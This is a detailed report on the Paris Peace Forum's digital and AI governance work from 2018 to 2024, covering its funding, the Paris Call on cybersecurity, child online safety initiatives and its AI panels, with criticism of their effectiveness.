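# Digital and AI Governance at the Paris Peace Forum, 2018–2024

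## What the Paris Peace Forum is and how its value is disputed

The Paris Peace Forum is a French non-profit association that brings governments, international organisations, companies, foundations and campaign groups together in Paris each autumn. It focuses on global governance, the rules and institutions through which countries deal with problems that none of them can solve alone, from pandemics to cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. The Forum cannot make law. It gives participants a place to announce commitments, has a small staff that works on those commitments between meetings, and holds an exhibition of projects. It most resembles the Munich Security Conference, which covers defence, and the World Economic Forum in Davos, which covers business and the economy.

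### Founding and ties to the French state

The Paris Peace Forum was President Emmanuel Macron's idea. Justin Vaïsse, a historian who headed the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff, organised it under a mandate he accepted from Macron in 2017, according to GZERO Media's *Justin Vaisse*. Macron announced the event on 4 January 2018. The forum's rationale, set out in the ministry's *Paris Peace Forum official presentation brochure*, is that peace is more than a pause in fighting and also requires cooperation on climate and scarce resources, institutions that contain rivalry between powers, and regulation that checks inequality and abuses of power. This very broad definition explains how a peace conference came to give a fifth of its sessions to digital technology by 2024.

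Six founding members set up the association on 9 March 2018 under the French law of 1901, the usual legal form for non-profits in France. They were the French think tanks Ifri and the Institut Montaigne, Germany's Körber Foundation, the Mo Ibrahim Foundation (which works on governance in Africa), the university Sciences Po, and the French Republic, represented by its foreign ministry. The Paris Peace Forum's *2018 Annual Report* credits Macron with the impetus but describes the body that runs the event as independent. The European Commission (2018) wrote that Macron had created the Forum.

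In the early years the two were barely separate. Vaïsse represented the ministry among the founders and was also the association's first president. The ministry lent the Forum two diplomats in 2018 and, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *2019 Annual Report* (2020), five advisers and an assistant for the second edition, as the Forum calls its annual meetings. They then became more separate, at least formally. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, took over as president in 2019, and Vaïsse left the ministry to become director general, a post he held until June 2026. By 2024 three of the six founders no longer sat in the General Assembly, while Germany, Spain, Kenya and the European Commission did. Even so, the Paris Peace Forum's *2024 Activity Report* (2025) records that the main day of the seventh edition ended with a working dinner with Macron at the Élysée Palace,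 and that the French foreign minister had an office at the venue.

### What the Forum does in a year

The annual meeting is one of the Forum's three activities. The second is a set of policy initiatives, which are coalitions, calls and working groups that the staff support all year and present in the autumn. In 2024 the Forum had seven of these programmes, on African farming, nutrition, global health, minerals for the energy transition, the risk of overshooting climate targets, cybersecurity and AI. The cybersecurity work grew out of the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration of 2018.

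The Forum's third activity is project support, which begins with an open call. For the first edition, 860 teams from 116 countries and 20 international organisations applied, and a committee chose 121. A project had to address a governance problem within one of the Forum's five themes, involve several kinds of organisation, have a team of at least three people and the backing of a reputable institution, and be past the idea stage. The chosen teams received a stand in the exhibition area, the Space for Solutions. Ten projects a year go on to the Scale-Up Program, which offers mentoring and contacts but no money.

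The Forum calls its approach polylateralism. The French Embassy in New Zealand's *Wanted by the Paris Peace Forum* (2024) describes this as mobilising many kinds of actor to produce solutions for global public goods such as cybersecurity, food security and the regulation of AI. In practice, states, companies and civil society form a coalition around one problem without waiting for all governments to agree.

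Session formats have varied widely. The 72 debates of 2018 included ordinary panels, launches of new initiatives, brainstorms in which project leaders took advice from experts, and "fishbowls", where audience members could join the speakers. Five project leaders presented their work to five heads of state and government, who gave them recommendations. The 2019 programme added a crisis simulation in which three groups of 25 experts played out a climate and migration emergency in the Middle East and North Africa in 2030.

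Much also happens in private. On the eve of the 2024 edition, about 140 people attended twelve thematic dinners. A working day on development aid ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In 2022, negotiators from Venezuela's government and opposition met behind closed doors, and Fabienne Hara, then the Forum's secretary general, called the event "a discreet place of diplomatic negotiation". That may well be true, but outsiders have little means of checking what such meetings achieve.

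The figures in the table are the Forum's own. They come from its annual reports, its *Our impact* page, the summaries it issued after the fifth and sixth editions (Paris Peace Forum, 2022, 2023) and, for 2024, its *7th edition* page.

| Year | Theme or occasion | Venue or format | Participants | Projects shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Centenary of the 1918 armistice | Grande Halle de La Villette | 6,000 or 7,000 | 121 |
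| 2019 | Anniversaries of the International Labour Organization, the Geneva Conventions and the fall of the Berlin Wall | Grande Halle de La Villette | 7,000 | 114 |
| 2020 | Response to COVID-19 | Online | 12,000 | 100 |
| 2021 | Gaps in global governance | Online and in Paris | 15,000 online, 1,000 in Paris | 80 |
| 2022 | Riding out the multicrisis | Palais Brongniart | 4,800 | 70 |
| 2023 | Seeking common ground in a world of rivalry | Palais Brongniart | 4,200 | 60 |
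| 2024 | Wanted: a functioning global order | Palais de Chaillot, with events across Paris | 1,400 at the main venue, about 1,000 elsewhere | 10 or 20 |

Where the table has two figures joined by "or", the Forum's documents give different numbers, and they differ elsewhere too. For 2019, the annual report gives 35 heads of state and government in its text and 29 in its annex, while the *Our impact* page gives 33. The press release on the 2023 edition counted 90 panels and 350 speakers, but a summary by the Paris Peace Forum (2023), dated one day later, counted 85 and 400. These gaps are small, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single number.

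The number of projects on show fell at every edition from 2019 to 2024. The drop in 2024 was at least partly deliberate. Paris had already hosted the Olympic Games and several summits that year, so the organisers chose a smaller and "more exclusive" format and did not broadly invite heads of state. All ten projects shown in 2024 had been chosen the year before. At the eighth edition, in October 2025, attendance recovered to more than 4,000 and the number of projects rose to 30.

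### Who pays and who decides

The Forum's income was €5.0 million in 2018, €6.3 million in 2019, €11.2 million in 2023 and €7.5 million in 2024. The 2024 event was smaller and cost €2.1 million, down from €4.3 million in 2023, a drop equal to most of that year's fall in income. Spending on staff and consultants hardly changed and made up about half of all costs in 2024, whereas staff had accounted for only 8% in 2018. Over six years, the Forum changed from a conference with a small office into a permanent policy organisation that also holds a conference. Vaïsse had promised this in the 2019 report, where he wrote of a "Copernican revolution" that would put projects ahead of the event.

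Foundations and philanthropists are the largest source of the Forum's revenue, though their share fell from 51% in 2018 to 31% in 2024. Between 2018 and 2019, the share from companies fell from 21% to 15%, while the share from governments and public agencies rose from 24% to 33%. By region, 44% of the 2024 revenue came from Europe, 38% from North America and 7% from Africa. The total includes French public subsidies.

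The Forum's partners are reportedly all non-governmental, and none may cover more than 10% of its costs. The first claim does not fit the accounts, given the public money just mentioned. The second is hard to check because the accounts break revenue down by region and type of donor, not by name. The top category of partner in 2019 was for contributions of €500,000 to €700,000, in cash or in kind. A contribution at the upper end would have equalled about 11% of that year's costs, so the categories allowed a partner to exceed the limit, though this does not prove that any did.

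The General Assembly of members sets the budget and the bylaws, and a Steering Committee of prominent individuals gives advice. The most important body is the Executive Committee, which "shapes the program", approves partnership agreements and admits new members. Eleven people sat on it after the elections of March 2024, including Chris Sharrock, a vice president of Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with a seat. The French Republic, the European Commission and the Open Society Foundations also had seats. Neither Microsoft nor the French state was on the five-person Board that carries out the committee's decisions.

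### The case for the Forum

Lamy said in the 2019 report, "Sometimes governments can't act alone, sometimes international organizations can't act at all". He argued that other forces can then step in, and that the Forum's job is to combine them, quietly during the year and publicly in November. Vaïsse added that cooperation in most fields must now extend beyond the UN's 193 member states.

The argument is that a treaty needs the consent of states that are now at odds, and one large power can delay it for years, while a voluntary coalition needs only willing members. It can start small, write down a few principles and recruit later. Private firms also own and run much of the digital infrastructure, so any rule that governments agree among themselves still depends on companies to carry it out. Few intergovernmental meetings would seat companies and campaigners as equals with ministers. At the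 Forum's 2019 edition, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and India discussed digital rules on one stage with business executives, press freedom campaigners and Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia.

Macron has made the same case more combatively. According to Euronews (2019), he opened the 2019 edition by attacking the "idleness" of people who love existing institutions too much to question them. The Paris Peace Forum's *2025 PPF Activity Report* (2026) makes the case more gently, stating that the Forum's projects demonstrate that countries can still find new ways to cooperate in a polarised time.

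Just before the Forum opened in November 2018, Célia Belin analysed it and found that this "Macron touch" assumes that the established multilateral system has failed and that unconventional solutions can repair it. Many of the Forum's critics would agree with the first assumption. The second needs evidence, and Lamy accepted the burden of providing it when he wrote that "reality is the sole measure of our success".

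The Forum sometimes gives itself generous credit. It describes itself as a catalyst for the ACT Accelerator, the international effort to supply COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments, and for a fund that supports independent media. Its review of the 2023 edition also lists €1 billion in humanitarian funding for Gaza. Governments announced that money at a conference that Macron convened the day before the Forum opened, which the Forum counts as part of the edition. It is doubtful that the funding depended on the Forum. In the same review, Vaïsse more cautiously described a "modest contribution" to current crises, which he called mainly a job for states, diplomats and the UN. He saw the Forum's real value in preventing later conflicts. That is a fair description of its aim, but as a claim about its value it is almost impossible to refute.

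### The case against it

The oldest complaint is that the Forum is public relations for France and its president. Critics of the first edition pointed to France's arms sales and to the invitation to Saudi Arabia, weeks after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. *Emmanuel Macron the talking shop president is on the hunt* (2023), a hostile opinion piece in Brussels Signal, uses the Forum as an example of a government that believes "something exists if you've talked about it enough". It also portrays the Forum as shielded from a foreign ministry that Macron distrusts, although the ministry is a founder of the Forum and lends it diplomats. The Forum's funding partly counters the public relations charge, since French sources supplied less than 12% of its income in 2018 and American ones 51%. But France can get credit for the Forum without providing most of the money, and the dinners at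 the Élysée and the French ministers on the programme (ten in 2019) suggest that it does.

Other critics say that the Forum gathers people who already agree. A November 2018 commentary on the Canadian site rabble.ca described it as an elite discussion without the opponents of multilateralism. Donald Trump, who was in Paris for the armistice ceremony, did not attend. The Forum can answer that China's vice president spoke at the opening in 2019, that its rules for debates call for contradictory views, and that a former Israeli prime minister and a former Palestinian foreign minister shared a panel in 2024, although those two came to present a joint peace plan. The mix of speakers has not widened much, with Europeans making up 53% of them in 2018 and 51% in 2024. Belin had named a diverse crowd as one measure of success, and the Forum's record on it is middling.

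The objection about companies matters most for digital policy. On 12 November 2018 the left-wing daily L'Humanité claimed in a headline that Macron was inventing peace "made in Gafam", the French acronym for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. In its strongest form, the objection goes beyond sponsorship. It is that, while governments are deciding how to regulate these firms, a forum that treats them as partners in writing norms lets them help choose which questions are discussed, favours voluntary promises over binding law, and gives them a respectable answer when legislators ask what they are doing. Microsoft's role fits this argument, since its president launched the Paris Call with the French foreign minister in 2018 and the company later gained a seat on the committee that shapes the forum's programme.

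In the Forum's defence, Microsoft holds one of eleven seats, companies have provided a minority of the funds, and a coalition without the firms that run the systems would have little to coordinate. These points answer the charge that companies control the Forum, but not quite the charge that they influence it, since a company can have influence with one seat and no majority.

On 9 November 2023 Politico reported critics' complaint that the Forum added to "conference overkill" in a season that already has the UN General Assembly, the G20 and the annual climate summit. Five days later Vaïsse said that other events were coming to Paris to use the momentum that the Forum had created. Both views can be true, but the organisers' decision to shrink the 2024 edition because of a busy Paris calendar suggests that they also saw crowding as a problem.

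Supporters and critics of the Forum mostly agree on who attends, who pays and who sits on which committee. They disagree about its effects, including whether companies and governments that signed a commitment in Paris then did anything they would not otherwise have done. It is also unclear whether the AI sessions shaped what governments and companies later decided, above all at the AI Action Summit of February 2025, or merely came before those decisions. Nor is it clear whether the hundreds of projects that have had a stand or a mentor gained money, partners or users because of the Forum, or would have done so anyway.

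## Commitments on cybersecurity, child safety and information, and what followed

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, dated 12 November 2018, was the Forum's first digital commitment. UN talks on how states should behave online had stalled the year before, and France hoped to revive them, according to the Inquirer's *France seeks global talks on cyberspace security* (2018). An adviser to Macron described the internet as "managed, but not governed". France responded with a short declaration that companies, universities and campaign groups could sign alongside governments.

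In the text, which the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs published, signatories affirm that international law applies in cyberspace and express their willingness to cooperate on nine aims:

1. Protect people and critical infrastructure from serious or indiscriminate cyberattacks.
2. Protect the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that keep it running.
3. Help prevent foreign interference in elections by cyber means.
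4. Prevent the online theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial gain.
5. Stop the spread of malicious software and techniques.
6. Make digital products secure throughout their life and supply chain.
7. Encourage good "cyber hygiene", meaning basic security habits.
8. Stop companies and other private actors from "hacking back" at their attackers.
9. Promote international norms of responsible behaviour online.

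Very little of this can be checked, because signatories agree to "support efforts", "develop ways" and "take steps". The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2019, at the Forum and at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin.

Jean-Yves Le Drian, then foreign minister, presented the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the Paris Peace Forum's venue in La Villette. Macron officially launched it later that day at UNESCO, where he opened the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. This sequence comes from Sharing4Good's *A call to tackle new threats together*, a repost of a French ministry text. Digital Watch's *Macron launches Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* also places the launch at UNESCO. The Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* page is therefore only partly right in giving the Paris Peace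 Forum as the place of launch.

Counts of the Paris Call's first signatories differ by about a hundred. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* counted 370, including 51 governments and more than 200 companies and business associations. The Council of Europe counted more than 50 states, 90 NGOs and academic bodies, and 130 companies, or about 270 in all. The lower figure fits later totals better. NTI's *The Paris Call* reports that 158 more supporters joined in late November, taking the total past 400, and MeriTalk put it at more than 420 in December. If 370 had signed on the first day, the total would have been about 530. Most of the gap is in the number of companies, so Microsoft may have included firms that were not yet on the official list, but that is a guess.

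### Who stayed out and who joined later

The United States, Russia and China did not sign the Call. Neither did Australia or Israel, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Hot air’ from Paris won’t power the future of cybersecurity*. The US State Department supported the Call's objectives but had "reservations with certain elements of the text itself", which it did not name. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it "a lot of hot air". MIT Technology Review's *France has launched a global cyber arms pact* described the Call as over-ambitious and shunned by the countries that matter. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, thought it was a step in the right direction, but he doubted that authoritarian and liberal states could agree even on what to discuss and would have started with liberal democracies alone.

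Some companies signed the Paris Call before their governments did. Google, Facebook, Intel and Citigroup signed in 2018, when the United States had not, and Huawei signed in 2019, when China had not. But a company's signature does not bind its country's intelligence services, which are behind some of the most damaging cyberattacks.

The Paris Call gained signatories quickly at first, but growth then nearly stopped. On its first anniversary, Microsoft reported more than 1,000 signatories, including 74 states. *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* (Lété, 2021) recorded 79 states, 33 other public authorities, 374 civil society bodies and 688 companies as of February 2021. A Paris Call working group counted about 80 states and 1,200 supporters in November 2021, and the Forum's page still gives those totals.

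The Paris Call gained its most important new supporter at the 2021 edition, when US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would join. EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen announces the EU will join the Paris Call* (2021) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the EU's support at the same edition. All the EU's member states had signed in 2018, so this added the backing of the EU institutions but no new country. The American reversal was a real gain, and Washington Examiner's *Answering the Paris Call* welcomed it as a step for US leadership. But the United States had elected a new president since 2018, and his support for multilateral agreements explains the decision at least as well as anything the Call's supporters did.

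Interpol joined the Call in 2023. The Paris Peace Forum described this as the first time an international organisation had supported the Call, which is true only if the EU is not counted as an international organisation. Two Interpol officials later contributed to the Call's work on AI.

### Cyber-mercenaries and the Pall Mall Process

The Call's follow-up has mostly consisted of working groups and reports. In March 2021 the French foreign ministry created six groups to put the principles into practice. One of them sought a larger role for companies and civil society in UN cyber negotiations. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call* includes its results. In 2022 another workstream compiled examples of public-private cooperation against ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The Paris Peace Forum intended this compendium for the Counter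 Ransomware Initiative, an intergovernmental group.

By 2023 the focus had moved to cyber-mercenaries, private firms that sell hacking tools or services. The Forum published a plan for making their market more transparent and aimed to agree by 2024 on a text regulating their use. The achievements it listed for 2024 include no such text. The Forum instead reported supporting the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024 to counter the misuse and spread of hacking capabilities. It held a workshop on the process alongside UN talks in March, and in November it helped organise a meeting of 100 representatives of governments, companies, civil society and universities.

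Of the Paris Call's themes, this one has the clearest link to a government-led process, the Pall Mall Process. The Forum describes itself as a "key partner" in that process, and the meetings support this description. They do not show that the Call led to the process, because France sponsored both and could have taken up the subject without the Forum.

### The Foresight Hub and AI

In November 2024 the Forum set up the Paris Call Strategic Foresight Hub, a group of experts from security companies, universities and international bodies. Its first task was to study how AI would change cyberattacks, in time for the AI Action Summit. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) drew on five workshops and a survey of 50 people from the Call's community, most of them in Europe and North America.

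They concluded that, in the short term, AI would probably not change what attackers want, whom they target or the kind of damage they do. It would make attacks faster and more frequent and allow less skilled people to carry them out. They therefore argued that governments should first see whether existing cybersecurity rules can be adapted, and write new ones only for severe risks that those rules cannot handle. They proposed a five-step method for making that choice. They also favoured mandatory reporting of AI misuse and a better balance of responsibility between AI developers and users, since current governance concentrates on developers.

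Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure helped to fund this work and supplied contributors. Moving some responsibility from developers to users would suit Microsoft, which sells AI products. Mandatory reporting would suit it less, so the report does not simply serve its sponsors' interests. Still, companies that may face new rules helped to write advice on when new rules are needed, and the Forum's critics object to this kind of influence.

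The Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched the successor project, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), in July 2026. Its tasks are to build a shared, regularly updated body of evidence on AI misuse and to find ways to fund independent testing of what advanced models can do in cyberspace. When announcing the project, the Forum said existing evidence was too fragmented to give policymakers a baseline. The Foresight Hub had called for better information sharing 17 months earlier, so progress on that point had been slow. The Forum scheduled INTAiC's first results for its ninth edition, in November 2026.

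### Child safety: from a call to a laboratory

At the 2021 edition, France and UNICEF launched a call to stand up for children's rights online. A month earlier, the whistleblower Frances Haugen had revealed Facebook's internal studies of Instagram's harms. Eight states signed the call, including Italy, Argentina, Jordan and Morocco, as did Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok and Twitter. The United States did not sign. The text listed dangers such as cyberbullying, sexual abuse and violent radicalisation, and asked governments and online services to protect children from them. Macron wanted parental controls switched on by default on some devices and services.

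Campaigners at the event were divided. In DT Next's *Leaders in Paris call for protecting children online*, Nora Fraisse, who founded an anti-bullying group after her daughter's suicide, welcomed the "international pressure" on the companies. Justine Atlan of e-Enfance, a French child protection group, thought new safety features would achieve little while children could lie about their age.

A year later Macron turned the call into something closer to a research programme, the Children Online Protection Lab. He launched it at the Élysée on 10 November 2022, the eve of the fifth edition, with the presidents of Argentina and Estonia present, according to Qwant (2022), a French search engine that had signed the call. Under the charter in the Paris Peace Forum's *Children Online Protection Lab*, companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups agreed to test ways of protecting children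 and to give "appropriate consideration" to the results.

The idea was good because it would have replaced general promises with evidence. The rules were also fairly demanding. The Paris Peace Forum's *Charte du Laboratoire pour la Protection de l'Enfance en Ligne* (2023) requires every proposal to include a plan for measuring whether it works. The Lab is to choose three to five projects a year, and members can volunteer to test each one. A scientific committee then assesses the projects' effectiveness and limits in a public report.

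Two products came out of the first year. One was DISRUPT, a tool for people whose intimate images have been, or might be, shared without their consent. The French hotline Point de Contact runs it. A victim reports an image, an analyst checks it, and software turns it into a hash, a digital fingerprint that platforms can use to recognise and block copies. The other was an online game in which teenagers investigate a case of harassment at a school, according to Better Internet for Kids.

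In November 2023 the Forum wrote that the Lab had put several solutions "to the test in the past year". For DISRUPT, this can hardly mean a test of results, because the tool only opened to the public on 20 November, nine days after that year's Forum closed, according to Point de Contact's *Laboratoire de la Protection de l’Enfance en ligne* (2023). At the 2023 Forum, the Lab chose online harassment as its theme for 2024, with particular attention to "revenge porn", as AI-generated images were multiplying on social networks.

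The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *The Children Online Protection Lab* (2024) shows that the Lab was still organising itself in February 2024. It was asking supporters what money and other resources they could offer and inviting ideas for experiments. Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American body that collects reports of abuse, had just joined. The ministry updated the page in February 2026, but it includes no findings from the first trials or the 2024 theme. There appears to be no published scientific report from any cycle, so it is impossible to say whether anything the Lab tested makes children safer.

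DISRUPT narrowly survived. In March 2025 the Socialist deputy Isabelle Santiago, in *Projet DISRUPT lancé par l'association Point de contact*, warned the interior minister that Point de Contact, the association that launched the project, could close within weeks for lack of money. It stayed open and handled almost three times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. Platforms and hosting services removed 97% of the illegal content it flagged, but only 64% of intimate images shared without consent, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Without the French hosting company OVHcloud, the overall removal rate falls to 73%, according to Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026).

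DISRUPT is meant to stop images before they spread, which these removal rates do not measure. It depends on platforms checking uploads against its fingerprints, and in 2026 the association was still recommending that all online services use such databases. The need for them has since grown. Point de Contact identified 35,217 web pages of child sexual abuse material in 2025, of which 3,783 showed AI-generated or drawn images (*Rapport d’activités 2025*, 2026).

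On 10 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit, the Forum announced another coalition, on AI and children, which it leads with everyone.ai, an organisation that works on the effects of AI on child development. The aims are shared guidelines for AI products that children use, long-term research on how AI affects their development, and AI education for parents, teachers and policymakers. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the participants, along with nine governments, including France, Denmark, Mexico and Senegal. Of the large platform companies that had signed in 2021, only Google was on the list. The announcement gave no deadline for the guidelines and no method for checking whether companies follow them. The Lab's written rules had been stricter on both points.

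### Extremist content and disinformation

The Forum has also hosted initiatives that began elsewhere. New Zealand and France created the Christchurch Call in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Governments and online services that support it commit to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its fifth leaders' summit took place during the Forum's 2023 edition, with Macron and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. According to the Forum's press release, 17 countries, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the commitment at that summit, but these appear to be the figures for the original adopters in 2019, not new supporters. The Call influenced the Forum's own work, since the Lab's charter cites it as a model of cooperation between governments and companies.

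The Information and Democracy initiative deals with the reliability of news and public debate. It began in 2018, when a commission convened by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders issued a declaration of principles. In 2019 governments formed a partnership based on the declaration, and civil society groups set up a separate body to advise them. The initiative's third summit, held at the 2023 Forum, backed a project to assess the information available to people during conflicts and another on international cooperation. The Forum credited the summit with giving both "decisive impetus" but did not say what either would produce.

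### Whether the signatures changed anything

The common objection to all these texts is that a company can sign and carry on as before. Lété's assessment of the Paris Call, the fullest by an outsider, largely supports this objection. He found that compliance was voluntary and that the Call had no means of pressing signatories to respect its principles or of tracking whether they did. He proposed measurable goals for each working group and a liaison office that could eventually monitor compliance.

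Despite his criticism, Lété considered the Call the best available tool for bringing such different actors together on the governance of cyberspace. The web page for the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* lists Microsoft as a partner in the publication, which is a reason to discount the praise a little and take the criticism seriously.

Supporters reply that norms work slowly. Once many governments and companies have endorsed a principle, others can cite it when someone breaks it, and breaking it becomes more embarrassing. Drew Mitnick of the digital rights group Access Now told Airforce Technology that the commitments would limit some real harms, such as the spread of malicious tools. Lété also defended norms as a long-term foundation for security, but he argued that states respect a norm when they gain from it or lose by staying outside it, and that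 with UN negotiations deadlocked, neither condition was reliably in place.

Supporters also argue that an open text lets absent states join later, and here their case is stronger. The United States joined the Paris Call three years after refusing it, and by 2024 it had a seat on the Lab's executive committee, although it had not signed the 2021 children's call. Joining a coalition shows that a state has changed its position, but it would take separate evidence to show that its conduct has changed.

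Child safety is a better test than cybersecurity because outsiders can see how a platform treats its users. The think tank interface tested eight services popular with minors and found that all of them relied on users to state their own age at sign-up, a problem Atlan had raised at the launch. Five of the eight (Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitch and YouTube) belong to companies that signed the 2021 call. In November 2025, 27 data protection authorities examined how websites and apps treat children, and Biometric Update's *‘Privacy Sweep’ finds EU online safety measures stagnating over past decade* reported little progress in ten years. Atlan's organisation, e-Enfance, which also sits on the Lab's executive committee, called the platforms' response to violence against minors inadequate in its *First Transparency Report*.

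The 2021 call was worded in general terms, so none of this proves that a company broke a specific promise. But if the call had changed how the large platforms operate, these checks should have shown some sign of it.

Binding law has given campaigners stronger tools. In March 2025 the French regulator named Point de Contact a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges online platforms to give its notices priority. The duty does not cover search engines or web hosts, and platforms can still disagree that a given image is illegal. X, which had signed the 2021 call as Twitter, ended its membership of Point de Contact and its financial support in 2026, but it is still legally required to prioritise the association's notices.

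## How AI moved to the centre of the programme

AI was on the Forum's programme from the first edition in 2018, but for years it was a minor subject compared with cyberattacks and disinformation. The 2018 panel brought together Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Antoine Bordes, a director of AI research at Facebook, and Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner. Al Olama compared AI to a black box, according to The National's *Paris Peace Forum*. He said some countries do not care what is in the box as long as the answer is good, while the EU wants everyone to fit inside it and others only want the biggest one. Moedas thought the EU was "ten steps behind" in understanding the technology. The speakers agreed that the main issue was inclusion within and between countries, which became the Forum's main AI theme in 2024.

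At the same edition, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2018), in *World Leaders ‘Cannot Be Sleepwalkers’ about Climate Change, Rising Nationalism*, asked states to ban weapons that could choose and attack people on their own. He accepted looser regulation in other areas because innovation moves so fast, but only if "rigorous monitoring" of commitments made up for their lack of legal force. That condition is a useful test for the promises that AI companies later discussed at the Forum.

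A year later, Guterres (2019) gave a darker speech, *Amid Widening Fault Lines, Broken Relations among Great Powers, World ‘in Turmoil’*. He feared that the world's two largest economies would split the planet between them, each with its own internet and its own AI. He also warned of a technological divide, with whole sectors of the labour market disappearing, private surveillance spreading and lawmakers falling behind the pace of computing. He proposed that governments, companies, researchers and civil society set "red lines" together at the UN, which is close to what the Forum was offering in Paris.

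The Paris Peace Forum's summary of its main digital session in 2019 does not mention AI. The session was a ministerial meeting of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of foreign ministers that France and Germany had launched that September. Marietje Schaake of the CyberPeace Institute moderated, and the speakers included the heads of Siemens France and Naver France. According to the summary, the session covered privacy, legal certainty for businesses and threats to reliable information, and the aim was to avoid both laissez-faire and authoritarian control. Three of the eight initiatives launched on the Forum's stage that year were digital, but none was about AI. AI did come up elsewhere at the Forum. According to IEU Monitoring, a UNESCO official talked on a panel about the AI Civic Forum, a project for public deliberation on AI.

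### Few traces between 2020 and 2022

AI is harder to trace through the next three editions. The 2020 meeting concentrated on COVID-19. In 2021 the Körber Foundation, one of the Forum's founders, ran a foresight workshop on the global governance of AI, according to its *Paris Peace Forum 2021*. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together governments and experts, held a larger, separate gathering in Paris that overlapped with the Forum. This was its second summit, held on 11 and 12 November 2021, according to ActuIA. AFD, the French development agency, listed six themes for the 2022 Forum, including a "safer and ethical digital world" but none specifically on AI.

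The most regular AI activity in these years was a series of private meetings between Macron and the Global Tech Thinkers, a group of academics and experts on digital issues from around the world. They met during the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions. The group was meant to formulate recommendations, and in 2023 the meeting was followed by a dinner with companies and institutions. The Paris Peace Forum reported the 2023 meeting but did not give any of the recommendations, and it is not clear what came of the group's access to a head of state.

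One of its co-chairs was Martin Tisné, who had joined the Forum's Steering Committee in 2019 and spoken at that year's ministerial session. He later ran AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropic Omidyar Group, and took part in almost every later stage of the Forum's work on AI.

Vaïsse has said that the Forum's interest in sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries began in 2022. The projects chosen for support that year fit this account, and included one using AI for public problems in Latin America and an African-led index of responsible AI, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *2023 Activity Report* (2024). This interest is less evident in the debates.

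### 2023: generative AI reaches the main stage

By the 2023 edition, no conference on global governance could ignore AI. ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022 and gained 100 million users within weeks. At the end of October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on voluntary rules for companies that develop AI, and within days Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (de Roucy-Rochegonde, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, 2025). The Forum opened the following week, and its focus on AI was a response to these events at least as much as a plan of its own.

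The French Embassy in the Philippines' *Sixth Paris Peace Forum* (2023) promised that key players in generative AI would discuss its main risks. The high-level session that followed had six prominent speakers:

- Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft
- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist
- Zeynep Tüfekçi, a sociologist of technology
- Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, who also sat on the Forum's Steering Committee
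- Chen Qiufan, a science fiction author
- Ian Bremmer, the head of the consultancy Eurasia Group and an adviser to the UN on AI

Smith had spent much of 2023 calling for governments to license the most capable models, while LeCun had argued that regulating AI research would be counterproductive. The Forum's review of the edition lists the speakers but not their arguments, so there is no written record of whether the two men argued over licensing or whether anyone changed position.

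On 10 November, Tisné moderated a 45-minute panel on what AI governance needs, from public infrastructure to democratic control. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Governance* (2023), the panel was meant to bring together organisations already analysing AI's risks and reporting incidents. It had speakers from the OECD, the UN's disarmament research institute, Research ICT Africa and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, but none from an AI company.

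Microsoft did take part in a session the next day. The Doha Forum organised it with the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and a Qatari research institute to present a report on the future of international cooperation ahead of the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity* (Ponzio, Yusuf and Al Baker) describes a discussion about spreading the benefits of AI to all countries while reducing the risks. Chris Sharrock of Microsoft spoke alongside a former president of the UN General Assembly and the head of the Datasphere Initiative. Neither this session nor the panel appears to have published any conclusions.

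Reporters Without Borders launched the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism at the 2023 Forum after drafting it with 20 partners and a 31-member international committee. Under its ten principles, newsrooms should stay accountable for everything they publish, be open about their use of AI and keep a clear line between real and synthetic material. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate, summarised it as "Humans above machines". The charter is voluntary, like the Paris Call, and does not bind the companies that build AI systems. It is easier to apply than the Call because it addresses one profession and describes steps an editor can take.

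### 2024: who gets access to AI

In 2024 the Forum gave its AI sessions a common heading, "On the Road to the 2025 AI Action Summit". The largest panel was on the AI divide. Its speakers included the French foreign minister, the UN's technology envoy, executives from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, representatives of the Gates and McGovern foundations, and two entrepreneurs with African businesses, Kate Kallot of Amini and Karim Beguir of InstaDeep. According to the Forum, all of them stressed the need to work together to give developing countries the infrastructure and skills to use AI.

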